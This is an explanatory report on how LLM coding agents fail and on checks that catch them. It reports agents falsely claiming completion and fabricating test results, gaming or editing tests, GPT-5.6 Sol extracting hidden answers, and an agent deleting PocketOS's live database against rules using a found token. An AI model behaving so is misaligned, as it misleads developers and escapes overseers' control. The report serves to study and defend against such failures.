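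There was more time for a rescue, however. Shen and colleagues place the point of no return where the chance of success is reliably below 15% and stays there. This came a median of six steps after the decisive step, compared with the one-step window in Zhao and colleagues' study. The definitions differ, so the two figures are not directly comparable. But the one-step window may be too pessimistic, because a single record shows only that the agent did not recover that time, while restarts can show that it sometimes would have.

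Shen and colleagues also asked four OpenAI models (GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6 Astra, GPT-5.5 and o3) to mark the first mistake in each failed run. The chance of success did not fall at the marked step for 66% of the 162 labels, and only seven labels matched the decisive step. The two GPT-6 models also marked mistakes in eight of ten successful runs. A human engineer avoided most of those false alarms, but the chance of success did not fall at the marked step for five of the ten human labels that the researchers tested.

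This doesn't refute Zhao and colleagues' labels, because the tasks were different. The four models had to find the first mistake, which an agent may later correct, while Zhao and colleagues' annotators looked for the error that decided the outcome. The annotators agreed closely on the timing, but they had started from the same model's draft. In Shen and colleagues' study, the engineer and Claude Opus 5.5 worked separately and gave the same answer on 15 of 30 failed runs.

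Some failures may have no single decisive step. In 30 of the 47 failures, the chance of success fell over several steps. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) argues that agents fail on long tasks because they rarely catch or reverse an early mistake, but it acknowledges that marking one decisive step simplifies failures with several causes. Even Shen and colleagues' method recovered the exact step in only 28% of simulated repetitions. They also studied only tasks that the agent sometimes solved and sometimes failed, which were 21 of the 150 in their sample. When the agent can't solve a task at all, its chance of success is zero from the start, so no step can lower it.

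### Run length and task difficulty

*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) points out that errors are not randomly distributed across runs, so task difficulty may account for part of the link between errors and failure. It may also account for part of the contrast between five-step and 12-step recoveries, since harder tasks could produce both longer repairs and more failures.

Mehtiyev and Assunção compared 9,374 runs by 19 agents, nearly all of which attempted every task in SWE-bench Verified. For each agent, failed runs were longer than successful ones, by 14% to 112%. Majgaonkar and colleagues had reported the same pattern for three agents in 2025, with differences of 12.6% to 82.5%, and suggested that early stopping could reduce waste.

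Mehtiyev and Assunção then compared different agents on the same task, and the result reversed. On the 416 tasks that only some agents solved, successful runs averaged 44.0 steps and failed ones 39.6. The successful runs were longer on 63% of these tasks.

An invented example with two agents and three bugs shows how both results can hold.

| | Easy bug | Medium bug | Hard bug |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful agent | 24 steps, solved | 44 steps, solved | 64 steps, failed |
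| Hasty agent | 20 steps, solved | 40 steps, failed | 60 steps, failed |

Each agent's failed runs are longer than its successful ones, because hard bugs take more steps and agents fail on them more often. On the medium bug, the only one where the agents get different results, the longer run succeeds. A limit of 42 steps would save money on the hard bug, but it would also stop the careful agent just before it fixed the medium one.

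This second comparison holds the task constant but compares different agents, and the better agents may take more steps in general. Mehtiyev and Assunção also had only one run per agent and task, so they could not compare an agent's successful and failed attempts at the same bug. They advise against using run length alone to detect failure.

### What successful agents do early

The order of actions was more informative than their number. Agents that read more code before their first edit solved more tasks, with a correlation of 0.68 between the step of the first edit and the success rate. Agents that spent more of their first ten steps editing solved fewer, with a correlation of −0.78. One agent with Claude Opus 4.5 typically made its first edit after about nine steps, while the agent with Claude 3 Opus, from 2024, began editing immediately.

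More testing also correlated with more success, though the correlation was weaker, at 0.50. Agents spent between 0.1% and 39.3% of their steps on validation. The one with the lowest share, Trae with the model Doubao-Seed-Code, still solved 78% of the tasks, so a strong model can sometimes succeed without tests of its own.

Mehtiyev and Assunção suggest that a monitor could flag premature editing within the first ten steps, before the run has cost much. There is reason to doubt this, because their correlations compare agents with each other, and each agent behaved much the same way on every task. Claude 3 Opus started editing at once whether the fix was simple or complex, and OpenHands with Claude Sonnet 4 waited between nine and ten steps in both cases. A monitor for early edits would therefore flag nearly all of Claude 3 Opus's runs and hardly any of OpenHands's. That could help a developer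 choose an agent, but it would do little to predict which of that agent's runs will fail.

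## False completion and checks on the claim to be finished

Failing runs are hard to recognise from their early steps, but almost every run ends with a message that someone can check against the work. A false completion is an incorrect claim that the work is finished, whether or not the agent meant to mislead.

Suppose a developer asks for a chat page where users can send messages, and the messages must still be there after the page reloads. The agent builds the page, writes four tests for sending messages, passes them all and reports that the page is finished, but it never wrote the code that saves the messages. Although the four tests are valid, this is a false completion because the agent skipped one requirement and reported the whole task as done.

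The agent could have submitted the same code and honestly reported that sending works but messages vanish on reload. The developer could then have decided what to do about the problem. After the false report, the developer may instead find out from users who have lost their messages.

False completion overlaps with stopping too soon, trusting weak tests and gaming tests. An agent that stops halfway and says so has stopped too soon, but it hasn't claimed anything false. *Diagnosing with Insights* (Bi, Gao and colleagues, 2026) lists premature termination separately from departures from the instructions, and also lists the opposite fault, continuing after the task is complete.

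An agent can wrongly claim to be finished because it tested its work only on inputs that the work handles correctly. It can also game a test, which means making the test pass without doing what the instruction asks, for example by editing the test or adding code that recognises the test's input. If it then reports success, the report is false, and the passing test is no evidence that the task is done.

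The standard for completion throughout is the task as the user stated it. An agent can fail a benchmark's hidden tests without having claimed anything false if those tests require something the instruction never mentioned.

### How failed runs end

In *Toward Scalable Terminal Task Synthesis via Skill Graphs* (April 2026), Fan, Yu and colleagues described 3,560 command-line tasks they generated automatically to train agents. They also sorted failed runs by type of error.

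| Error | Share of failed runs | Typical case |
|---|---|---|
| Partial implementation | 42.2% | The agent's own tests pass, but it silently skips part of the instruction |
| Over-trust in inline self-tests | 29.5% | The agent tries a few easy inputs and misses the edge cases |
| No verification | 12.9% | The agent writes the code and exits |
| Invented modules or options | 7.0% | The agent keeps calling things that do not exist |
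| Debugging loop | 5.1% | The agent repeats nearly the same command at least ten times |
| Explaining away failures | 3.3% | The agent calls failing tests "flaky" and finishes anyway |

The chat page belongs in the first row. In the first two rows, which cover 72% of the failures, the agent confidently marked the task complete based on its own checks. The third row probably contains many false completions too, but an agent can exit without testing and still describe its work accurately.

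These shares are rough. Three of the authors read 20 failed runs each and used their findings to write instructions for a model-based agent, which then sorted all the failed runs. Models often misidentify the causes of failures. In Bi and colleagues' tests, GPT-5.1 was the best model without extra structure, and it attributed only 18% of failures correctly. Each run also received only one label, so a run that both skipped a clause and tested only easy inputs counts under just one of those problems. Fan and colleagues tested several models, including MiniMax M2.7 and Tencent's Hy3 Preview, but their error analysis does not separate them.

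Zhao and colleagues looked for a more serious form of false completion, in which the agent invents evidence that it finished. They found this fabricated success in 26% of their failed runs. In 84% of these cases, the fabrication began at or after lock-in, and the median start was the lock-in step.

Their table of what agents do after lock-in puts fabrication at only 15% of failures, because it classifies each run by the activity that took up most of the remaining steps. If an agent spends twenty steps repairing the wrong problem and two inventing a test result, the run counts as a wrong repair. Of the runs that contained fabrication, 41% also contained other unproductive behaviour. The other 59% make up about 15% of all failures, which matches the table.

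The timing suggests that fabrication is usually a response to failure rather than its cause, so preventing it would rescue few runs. It would still reduce the damage, because a developer who hears that a failed run succeeded may add the change to the product instead of starting again.

The rate of false completion could be much higher than 26%, because an agent can make most false claims without inventing evidence. For example, the agent that built its shared folder in the wrong place had run a real check on the folder.

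### Gaming the tests

Test-gaming can make an agent look far more capable than it is. METR (2026) encountered this in June when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks to estimate the model's 50% time horizon. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol's Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) explains this measure as the time a person would need for tasks that the agent completes half the time.

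METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. It detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested in the same scaffold. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that stated the expected answer. The estimate depended almost entirely on how METR scored these attempts.

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
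|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | – |

An invented example shows how the scoring can matter this much. On ten long tasks, a model solves four, cheats on four and fails two. Its success rate is 40% if cheating counts as failure, 67% if the evaluator discards the four tasks it cheated on, and 80% if cheating counts as success. The time horizon is the task length at which success falls to 50%, so these tasks are longer than the model's horizon under the first rule and shorter than it under the other two. Discarding attempts also left METR with no data for several of the most informative long tasks, which helps to explain the very wide interval.

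A developer who wants working software should count a cheated task as a failure. That treatment may understate what the model could do if it worked within the rules, however, and METR does not consider any of the three figures a robust measure of capability. All three also depend on METR having spotted the cheating. (OpenAI had to approve the post before publication, but METR reports that the review changed none of its conclusions.)

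*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) makes cheating easier to spot by altering the tests for ordinary coding tasks so that they contradict the instructions. If the instructions imply that a function should return 2, for instance, the altered test requires 3. In another version, the test suite requires both. The researchers told each agent to follow the instructions and leave the tests alone, so an agent could pass only by breaking the rules.

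Each version has 349 such tasks built from SWE-bench Verified and 103 from LiveCodeBench, a set of shorter programming problems. GPT-5 passed 54% of the SWE-bench tasks with contradictory tests, which it could only do by cheating. It cheated on 76% of the SWE-bench tasks with a single altered value, but on only 2.9% of the corresponding LiveCodeBench tasks.

Some of the cheating methods were elaborate. A Django test required one error code to equal two different strings, so GPT-5 created a new kind of object that counts as equal to any string. Claude Sonnet 3.7 added a counter to a database program so that the second call with the same input would give a different answer. More often, the Claude models simply edited the tests, which made up over 79% of their cheating on the contradictory SWE-bench tasks. GPT-5 and o3 used a wider mix of methods.

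Zhong and colleagues then changed the conditions under which the agents worked.

| Change | Tasks | Model | Cheating before | Cheating after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stricter instructions | LiveCodeBench | GPT-5 | 92% | 1% |
| Stricter instructions | LiveCodeBench | o3 | Over 85% | 33% |
| Stricter instructions | SWE-bench | GPT-5 | 66% | 54% |
| Stricter instructions | SWE-bench | Claude Opus 4.1 | 55% | 50% |
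| Permission to give up | SWE-bench | GPT-5 | 54% | 9% |
| Permission to give up | SWE-bench | o3 | 49% | 12% |
| Repeated attempts with feedback | SWE-bench | Average of all models | 33% | 38% |

Even the loosest instructions told the agent, in capital letters, not to change the tests. The strictest also told it to look for flawed tests and, if it found any, to stop and explain the flaws. These instructions worked very well on short problems but helped much less on large projects, so a developer cannot rely on wording alone.

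The researchers let agents give up by using a set phrase to end the run and ask for human help. This reduced performance only slightly on ordinary tasks and turned many potential false completions by OpenAI models into honest reports. It had much less effect on Claude Opus 4.1.

These percentages show how often agents cheated when cheating was the only way to pass, not how often they cheat in normal work, where most tasks have an honest solution. All the models date from 2025 or earlier. But METR's newer results come from tasks that were not designed to be impossible, so the problem has not disappeared with better models.

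### Checks on the claim, from cheap to expensive

*Harness Engineering*, a post by the software agency Cheesecake Labs, describes five completion checks, ordered from cheapest to most expensive. The first checks the structure of the output, and the last uses a judge model, Claude Opus 4.7, to review work by Claude Sonnet 4.6. Putting the cheap checks first in any such sequence is worthwhile only if they reject enough claims to justify their cost.

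The scaffold runs every command, so it already has a record of each command and its result. When the agent claims to be finished, a script can check that a test command ran after the last edit and succeeded. The script should read the scaffold's record rather than the agent's final message, because an agent can write a convincing test result without running anything.

If there is no such command, the scaffold sends the agent back to run one. At the end of a thirty-step run with 1,000 tokens per step, an extra step re-reads 30,000 tokens, which costs less than a cent at the cached price for Claude Opus 5.5. The tests may take much longer to run.

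This check would catch agents that exit without testing and those that dismiss failing tests. These two behaviors make up about 16% of the failures in Fan and colleagues' study. The check would accept the chat page, because the agent ran four tests and they passed.

**Tests the agent cannot edit.** Before the final test run, the scaffold can restore the original test files from a copy the agent cannot reach. In the auth.ts example, the agent might have made its three failing tests pass by deleting their contents. Running the originals would reveal this and would take one more test run.

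Before scoring, Zhong and colleagues undid any changes the agents had made to the tests. Agents could still read the tests, and they solved about as many ordinary tasks as before. The method worked especially well on Claude Opus 4.1, which mostly cheated by editing tests. It did not stop agents from writing code that recognises a test's input or from creating objects that compare as equal to everything.

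Hiding the tests reduced successful cheating to almost zero, but it also reduced performance on ordinary tasks. A developer could compromise by showing the agent some tests and keeping the rest hidden until the end.

Hidden tests also need protection from the agent. GPT-5.6 Sol put exploits into its intermediate submissions to reveal information about a hidden test suite. Running the tests on a separate machine and returning only a pass or fail leaves less to exploit, but a bare result also gives an honest agent less help in finding its mistake.

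**A list of requirements.** Restored tests don't catch an unmet requirement that no test covers. Partial implementation is the largest group in Fan and colleagues' table. To catch it, the check has to require evidence for every point in the instruction.

Anthropic built a scaffold around such a list in November 2025 to address problems described in *Effective Harnesses for Long-Running Agents*. Large projects outlast one context window, so a new session has to take over with no memory of the earlier work. Agents in later sessions sometimes saw that much of the code existed and wrongly declared the whole project finished. They also marked features as complete without testing them from start to finish.

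Prabaker and Wilson (2026), in *How to Build Agents That Run for Hours (Without Losing the Plot)*, explain how the scaffold works. An initial session turns the request into a file of features, each with steps for testing it and a flag that starts as "false". Every later session then follows the same routine:

1. It reads the progress notes, starts the application and confirms that the basics still work.
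2. It picks one feature whose flag is still false.
3. It writes the code and tries the feature in a browser.
4. If the feature works, it saves the code and changes the flag to "true".
5. If any flags are still false, another session begins.

Prabaker and Wilson give an example much like the chat page. The steps are to send a message, confirm that it appears, reload the page and confirm that it is still there. An agent that follows them can't overlook the missing code for saving messages.

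Writing the feature list takes one model session or some of the developer's time, while trying every feature in a browser takes much more work. The list can be wrong. Prabaker and Wilson report that the initial session sometimes listed hundreds of features, and later sessions had to carry out the first session's mistaken design decisions.

The agent also changes the flags itself, so it can mark an untested feature as working. Anthropic chose a structured data format partly because its models were less likely to overwrite it than ordinary text, but the format does not stop an agent from marking features falsely. A scaffold could have a separate program run the tests and let only that program change the flags.

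**A separate evaluator.** The most expensive option is to have another model inspect the work or use the product. In a March 2026 Anthropic engineering post, *Harness design for long-running application development*, Rajasekaran tested a scaffold with three agents. A planner expands a short request into a specification, a generator writes the code, and an evaluator clicks through the running application as a user would.

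The generator and evaluator agree on what "done" means before each stage. The generator proposes what it will build and how to test it, and the evaluator objects if the tests are weak or the plan is wrong. For one stage of building a video game maker, they agreed on 27 criteria. The evaluator then tested the work against each one, and if the score in any area was below the threshold, the generator had to revise its work.

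Rajasekaran gave the same request for a game maker to a single agent and to the full scaffold, both with Claude Opus 4.5.

| Set-up | Time | Cost | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 20 minutes | $9 | Game characters appeared but did not respond to the keys |
| Planner, generator and evaluator | 6 hours | $200 | The game could be played, with some rough edges |

The single agent's program looked finished until someone tried to play. Much of the extra $191 paid for a larger product rather than for checking, because the planner had turned one sentence into 16 features, far more than the single agent attempted. Each setup was also run only once. Prabaker describes the full scaffold as an expensive experiment and does not recommend it as a default.

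The evaluator did find faults that cheaper checks would miss. According to Prabaker and Wilson, one was a mistake in the order of the server's routes, which passed the automated tests but could have broken the finished application.

Rajasekaran found that agents rated their own output highly even when it was mediocre. A separate evaluator was also too lenient at first. It would identify a real problem, then dismiss it as unimportant and approve the work. Over several rounds, he read the evaluator's logs, found judgments he disagreed with and changed its instructions. Tuning the evaluator was easier than making the generator critical of its own work, but the evaluator still missed some bugs in less obvious features.

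Cheating is harder to detect when the evaluator only reads the record of a run. Zhong and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4 to identify cheating in complete records. The models caught 86% to 89% of it on the short LiveCodeBench problems. On the SWE-bench tasks, Sonnet 4 caught 42% to 50% and Opus 4 caught 57% to 65%.

Claude Opus 4, acting as the evaluator, missed a case in which the task was to stop a program from relying on outdated settings. An altered test required the program to prefer the outdated setting over the current one when both were present. Claude Opus 4.1 wrote code that did this and explained that it preserved compatibility with older versions. The evaluator accepted the explanation, although the code did the opposite of what the task required. Withholding the agent's explanations from the evaluator might help, because it would then have to compare the code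 with the task.

A stronger generator can make the evaluator unnecessary for some tasks. With Claude Opus 4.6, Rajasekaran moved the evaluation to the end of the build and found that the evaluator added little on tasks the model could already do reliably but still helped on harder ones. According to Anthropic's post, when the new scaffold built a music program in about four hours for $124, the evaluator found that users could not drag clips along the timeline. In the next round, it found a recording button that switched on and off without recording anything.

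The evaluator could not judge the music because Claude cannot hear. People who listened to the result told Prabaker and Wilson's audience that the application was good but the music was poor.

### Why the check has to wait for the claim

No check can catch a false completion before the agent claims to be finished. At step 10 of the chat run, the code for saving messages is missing, but it is also missing at step 10 of a good run that will write it at step 20. A monitor that reads both runs at step 10 has no reason to treat the missing code as a failure in one and unfinished work in the other.

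Earlier checks can still catch some of the actions that lead to false claims. If an agent tries to edit a test file, a hard-coded rule can block the edit immediately. In Zhong and colleagues' study, this would have blocked the Claude models' most common form of cheating, though some agents might have switched to another method.

A developer can also prepare much of the final check before the run starts by copying the tests to a safe place, recording which ones already fail, listing the requirements and deciding what evidence each one needs. For the chat page, the developer would write down the reload test while the instruction is still fresh. This takes a minute or two and makes it much harder for a partial result to pass the final check.

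Another option is to divide the task into parts and check each one when the agent claims to have finished it. If the chat page is the first of three features, this check finds the missing code before the agent builds the other two on top of it.

Splitting the work into shorter sessions, each with a fresh context, can also reduce the number of tokens the model processes. If each step adds 1,000 tokens, splitting a thirty-step run into three ten-step sessions cuts the total from 465,000 tokens to 165,000. If repeated text is billed at a tenth of the normal price, the cost saving falls from 65% to about 41%. The real saving is smaller still, because the agent has to read the progress notes and start the application again in each session.

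Fresh sessions were once also needed to keep a model from finishing too early. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 would do this as it approached its context limit. Rajasekaran found that Claude Opus 4.5 had largely lost this tendency, and he later let Opus 4.6 build for over two hours without dividing the work into stages. Newer models therefore need fewer divisions to stay coherent, but an early check on a feature can still be worthwhile if later features depend on it.

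### What happens when the agent goes back to work

After a check rejects the claim, the scaffold usually sends the agent back with the reason. This can repair a real omission, as it did with the music program, but it can also trap the agent in a loop if the check is impossible to pass, for example because a test contradicts the instruction or needs a password the agent does not have.

Prabaker and Wilson describe a Claude Code plugin that, like the `/goal` command, returns the agent to the task if it tries to stop too soon. The developer sets a completion condition and a maximum number of attempts. Without that maximum, a bad condition could keep the agent running indefinitely.

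Even a limited loop can be expensive because each attempt adds to the history. Suppose a thirty-step run fails its final check and the agent makes five more attempts of ten steps each. The run now has 80 steps, and the agent reads a total of 3.24 million tokens, about seven times as many as in the first thirty steps. Even with repeated text at a tenth of the price, the reading costs more than five times as much.

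Feedback also gives the agent more chances to find a way around the check. On average across the models Zhong and colleagues tested, repeated attempts raised the pass rate on ordinary SWE-bench tasks from 80% to 83% and the cheating rate on the impossible ones from 33% to 38%.

Whether repeated attempts do more good than harm depends on how many tasks are impossible because their tests are faulty, and on how harmful a false success is. If a false success does as much harm as an extra solution does good, repeated attempts help on balance as long as fewer than three in eight tasks are impossible. If it does ten times as much harm, the limit drops to about one in 18. These limits are rough because some passes on ordinary tasks also came from cheating.

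Allowing the agent to give up addresses both the retry loop and the gaming of tests. The agent can report that a test contradicts the instruction, and the scaffold can pass the problem to a person instead of making the agent try again. If the agent reaches the maximum number of attempts without giving up, the scaffold should mark the task as unfinished, even if the agent says it has finished.

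## Tool misuse and checks before a command runs

A bad command may do damage before anyone reads about it, unlike a false claim, which a developer can reject before relying on it. How much this matters depends on whether the command succeeds.

Suppose the agent fixing auth.ts tries to run the tests by calling `run_tests`, a tool the scaffold doesn't have. The scaffold returns an error, the code stays unchanged, and the agent can try `npm test` instead. Other failing calls leave out an input, give one in the wrong form or use an option that doesn't exist.

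Suppose the agent runs `npm test` correctly, but the tests begin by emptying a database, and the project's settings point to the live one. The tests pass, but they delete the customers' accounts. This is a harmful call, one that works but does damage or exceeds what the developer allowed.

A failing call usually produces an error message, but the `cd` command that left GPT-5 in the wrong folder failed silently. An agent can also misread an error, as Gemini 2.5 Pro did when it mistook a missing `sudo` program for a lack of permission. A harmful call may produce the same output as a good one, because the command did what it was written to do.

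### Checks on failing calls

Every tool has a schema, which lists its inputs and the type of each one. An editing tool might need a file path, the text to replace and the new text. If the model leaves out the path, the scaffold can reject the call and name the missing input in its reply. This check, called format validation, takes almost no compute, and the retry adds one step.

Format validation can't detect that the agent chose the wrong file. If the agent edits auth.test.ts when it should edit auth.ts, the call is still correctly formatted.

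Constrained output prevents malformed calls instead of rejecting them. At each step, a model assigns a probability to every possible next token. Software can set the probability of any token that would break the schema to zero and scale up the others. In an invented example, an input must be `read`, `edit` or `run`, and the right choice is `run`. The model gives 50% to the disallowed `execute`, 30% to `run`, 15% to `edit` and 5% to `read`. Setting `execute` to zero and scaling up the others raises `run` to 60%.

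| | Without the constraint | With the constraint |
|---|---|---|
| Right call (`run`) | 30% | 60% |
| Valid but wrong call (`edit` or `read`) | 20% | 40% |
| Visible error (`execute`) | 50% | 0% |

The constraint doubles the number of right calls, but it also doubles the number of wrong calls that produce no error. This is a good trade if a wrong call only reads the wrong file, but a worse one if it deletes something.

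Constraints can also apply to the code an agent writes. Many languages assign each value a type, such as number or text, and reject a program that uses a number where it needs text. In *Type-Constrained Code Generation with Language Models* (2025), Mündler, He and colleagues built a constraint for TypeScript, the language of auth.ts. It blocks tokens that would make a type error unavoidable. This cut compilation errors by more than half in the open-weight models they tested. The method needs control over how the model picks each token, which developers usually don't have when they use a model through a company's online service.

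Developers can instead check the code just after each edit. *SWE-agent* (2024), an early scaffold for coding agents, ran a linter on every edit and undid the edit if it introduced a syntax error. Using GPT-4 Turbo, SWE-agent solved 18% of the 300 bugs in SWE-bench Lite with the linter and 15% without it. The difference is only nine bugs, so some of it may be chance.

Newer models probably gain less from syntax checks because they make fewer syntax errors. Park and colleagues' bare scaffold also did about as well as the full ones, though that comparison changed many features at once, so it does not measure the effect of linting alone. Still, a syntax check takes so little time that it is worth running even if it only occasionally prevents a wasted step.

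Type checks need more careful timing than syntax checks. Suppose the agent renames a function in one file and then updates the five files that call it. After the first edit, a type checker will report errors in all five, even though the change is correct but unfinished. A syntax check after each edit would report no errors. The scaffold can therefore check syntax after every edit and check types once the agent has finished a group of edits.

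Neither check can guarantee that the code will run where the developer needs it. In September 2025, a developer using Claude Sonnet 4.5 reported that the agent had imported a real library into a program for Cloudflare Workers, a service that runs code on Cloudflare's servers. The library needed a component that Workers did not provide, so the live system crashed. Testing the program in the same environment before release would have exposed the problem, but this takes longer than running a linter, and someone has to set up the environment.

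### What developers report

The Cloudflare crash is one of 547 incidents in *What Breaks When LLMs Code?* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026). The study started with 16,586 GitHub reports from 13 projects, including Claude Code. Votes from three language models narrowed these to 789 that appeared to describe safety failures, and human reviewers confirmed 547. All the confirmed failures happened during ordinary work, not attacks.

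The researchers also collected 185 academic papers from 2020 to 2025 to see which risks others had studied. The table shows the categories closest to tool misuse. An incident can belong to more than one category.

| What the agent did | Incidents | Papers |
|---|---|---|
| Broke an explicit instruction or constraint | 221 | 2 |
| Destroyed data, code or system files without authorization | 134 | 0 |
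| Went beyond its permissions | 100 | 0 |
| Exposed secrets or private data | 44 | 13 |
| Damaged the computer's set-up or the release process | 24 | 0 |
| Called functions that do not exist in a real library | 10 | 4 |
| Used real functions wrongly | 9 | 1 |
| Imported a library that does not exist | 1 | 6 |

The last three rows are the closest to failing calls, and together they cover less than 4% of the incidents. That share doesn't measure how common failing calls are, because the sample was bound to contain mostly harmful calls. Few people report an error that the agent fixed one step later, and the researchers removed setup errors and bugs that had no effect on operations. They also excluded six agent frameworks because most of the reports about them concerned the tools and their use.

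Small technical mistakes can still lead to serious damage. Al Hasan and Biswas list wrong tool or API settings as a contributing factor in 134 of the 547 incidents. (An API is an interface through which one program sends requests to another.)

Of the reported incidents, 326 (60%) were rated high or critical in severity. People are more likely to report a lost database than a badly named variable, so this figure probably overstates the share of all agent failures that are severe. Bug fixing and setup accounted for over 65% of incidents, but they may also account for much of what developers ask agents to do. Nobody can calculate a failure rate from these reports without knowing how many tasks went well. The incidents come disproportionately from Claude Code, which is popular and has an active page for reporting problems. Many reports do not name the model.

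The reports are more useful as a record of how harmful calls happen. In one, a developer asked Claude Code to set up cloud services for a 35-megabyte development dataset. The agent chose a database that cost $375 a month and duplicated other services. Everything worked, and the developer learned of the problem six months later from a $2,400 bill. A suitable set-up would have cost about $30.

In another incident, an agent debugging part of a web service got an authorization error. It searched the developer's computer for credentials, found some in a settings file and put them in a web request, which left them in an outside service's logs. The error correctly indicated that the agent lacked access, but the agent's workaround did more harm than the error.

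### The PocketOS deletion

A similar search for credentials led to one of the best-known agent accidents of 2026. On 24 April, an agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, according to the Live Science article *I violated every principle I was given*. PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use for reservations, payments and vehicle tracking. Most of the details come from *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, a post that the company's founder, Jer Crane, wrote about 30 hours after the deletion.

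1. The agent, Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in the staging environment, a copy of the system for trying out changes. It ran into a credential that did not match. The scaffold could have paused here and asked Crane what to do. That would cost a few minutes of a developer's time whenever a login fails, and most failed logins are harmless.

2. The agent tried to fix the mismatch by deleting a volume, which is a storage disk attached to a service. Crane had not asked for this, and he writes that both Cursor's general instructions and his project's own rules prohibited destructive actions. Written rules cost almost nothing, but the model can fail to follow them. A read-only mode enforced by the scaffold would have been stronger, at the cost of one approval each time the agent moves from investigating to making changes.

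3. To delete the volume, the agent needed a token, a string of characters that works like a password for an API. It found one in a file unrelated to the task. A sandbox, which limits the files and connections the agent can reach, might have kept that file out of view. Somebody has to set up the sandbox and adjust it when a task needs something new.

4. Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains, but it also allowed its holder to delete volumes. A token limited to domains would have made the deletion fail with an error. If the hosting company offers such a token, choosing it takes a few minutes.

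5. The agent sent one request to Railway, the company that hosted the database. Railway's API deleted the live volume without asking for confirmation. A confirmation that only a person can give would have stopped it and would cost one interruption per deletion. A delay before the deletion takes effect would cost a couple of days of storage and interrupt nobody.

6. The volume's backups were on the same volume and disappeared with it. The most recent backup that Crane could find was three months old. Backups in a separate place cost extra storage, plus the time to test that they can be restored.

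The deletion took nine seconds. A monitor that reads the latest steps at intervals would have found it only afterwards, so only checks already in place before the request could have prevented it.

Crane restored the old backup and spent the next day helping customers reconstruct their bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. Some customers had people arriving to collect cars but no record of who they were. On 27 April, he announced that Railway had recovered the data, as Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) reported.

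Railway's version differs from Crane's on two of the six steps. Crane writes that Railway offered no way to limit a token. Replying for Railway in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab says developers could already limit tokens to one workspace, project or environment, though he admits that the process didn't make the right choice obvious. But apart from a permission system for outside apps, he lists no way to limit a token to particular actions, so a token for managing the live service's domains might still have been able to delete its database.

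The two accounts also disagree about the backups. Abdelwahab writes that Railway keeps separate disaster backups off-site, and that the deletion made the backups look unavailable on the customer's screen. The data was therefore recoverable all along, but Crane did not know this, and the business could not use the data during the days Railway took to restore it.

When Crane asked the agent to explain itself, it wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. Crane calls this text a confession. If the explanation is right, the accident began with a false premise, the most common cause of failure in Zhao and colleagues' study. But a model writes such an explanation afterward, from the record of what happened, so the text is weak evidence of the cause.

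The missing delay could have been a problem even without an agent. In *PostgresSQL Volume lost* (2026), a customer on Railway's support forum describes trying to remove one of two conflicting volumes with the same API request on 13 April and deleting the live one by mistake. In *Postgress volume lost* (2026), an employee replied that the API deletes volumes immediately and permanently, and that the 48-hour recovery period applied only to deletions on Railway's website. After the PocketOS deletion, Railway extended the 48-hour period to the API.

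### Why some actions can wait for a later check

The 48-hour delay gives someone time to notice and reverse a database deletion, though it doesn't make agents delete fewer databases. If an action can be undone, a check can come afterwards, and the developer only has to repair the actions that went wrong. Only a check beforehand can prevent the loss from an action that can't be undone, because a later check would find it only after it had happened.

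Suppose an agent makes 1,000 edits and ten permanent deletions, and one action in a hundred is wrong. A developer who costs $60 an hour takes five seconds to approve an edit and a minute to approve a deletion. A bad edit costs $1 to undo, while a bad deletion costs $50,000.

| | 1,000 edits | 10 deletions |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of approving each one in advance | $83 | $10 |
| Expected loss with no approval | $10 | $5,000 |

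Approving the edits costs more than eight times as much as all the mistakes it could prevent. Approving the deletions is worthwhile even if the developer catches only one mistake in a hundred, since that would still save $50 on average.

Whether a command can be undone can depend on the state of the project. If an agent deletes a file that the developer has saved in Git, anyone can restore it in seconds, but a file that existed only in the working folder may be lost. The command `git reset --hard`, which returns the project's files to an earlier saved version, erases any changes not yet saved in Git but is otherwise safe. A check therefore needs to examine the state of the project as well as the command.

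Snapshots, which are copies of the system at one moment, can make many actions reversible. They do not restore work done since the last copy, and in Crane's case that work was three months of reservations. They also cannot undo effects outside the system. If an agent sends a password to an outside service, the developer has to cancel the password and find out whether anyone used it.

Someone has to notice a reversible mistake before it can be undone. The developer with the $375-a-month database could have cancelled it at any time in those six months, at no further cost. A spending alert or a look at the first month's bill would have prevented most of the $2,400 loss. Reversibility gives a developer more time to check, but it doesn't help if the undo period expires before anyone looks.

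### Limits that do not need to recognise a mistake

Narrow credentials, sandboxes and snapshots work whether or not anybody recognises the agent's action as dangerous. If the agent's token lacks permission to delete volumes, a deletion will fail even when the agent presents it as a routine fix. Command rules, model classifiers and human reviewers have to identify the dangerous call, and each can get it wrong.

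| Control | Main cost | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow credentials | A few minutes for each credential | Harm within the area the credential covers |
| Sandbox | Setup, and changes when tasks need more access | Harm inside the sandbox or through permitted connections |
| Snapshots | Storage, and the time to restore | Lost recent work, leaks, payments and messages |
| Command rules | Writing the rules and keeping them current | Harmful actions that no rule describes |
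| Model classifier | Extra tokens and a short wait | Actions that the user appears to have approved |
| Human approval | Attention at every prompt | Dangerous commands that people approve out of habit |

A narrow credential usually takes the least effort of these checks for the protection it gives, because the developer sets it up once and the limit applies to every later run. It needs some upkeep, since each new job may need another credential. Agents can also create broad credentials themselves, so their permission to create credentials needs its own limit. In one case Anthropic reports, an engineer asked Claude for read-only access to billing information, and Claude tried to use a role with full control of the account.

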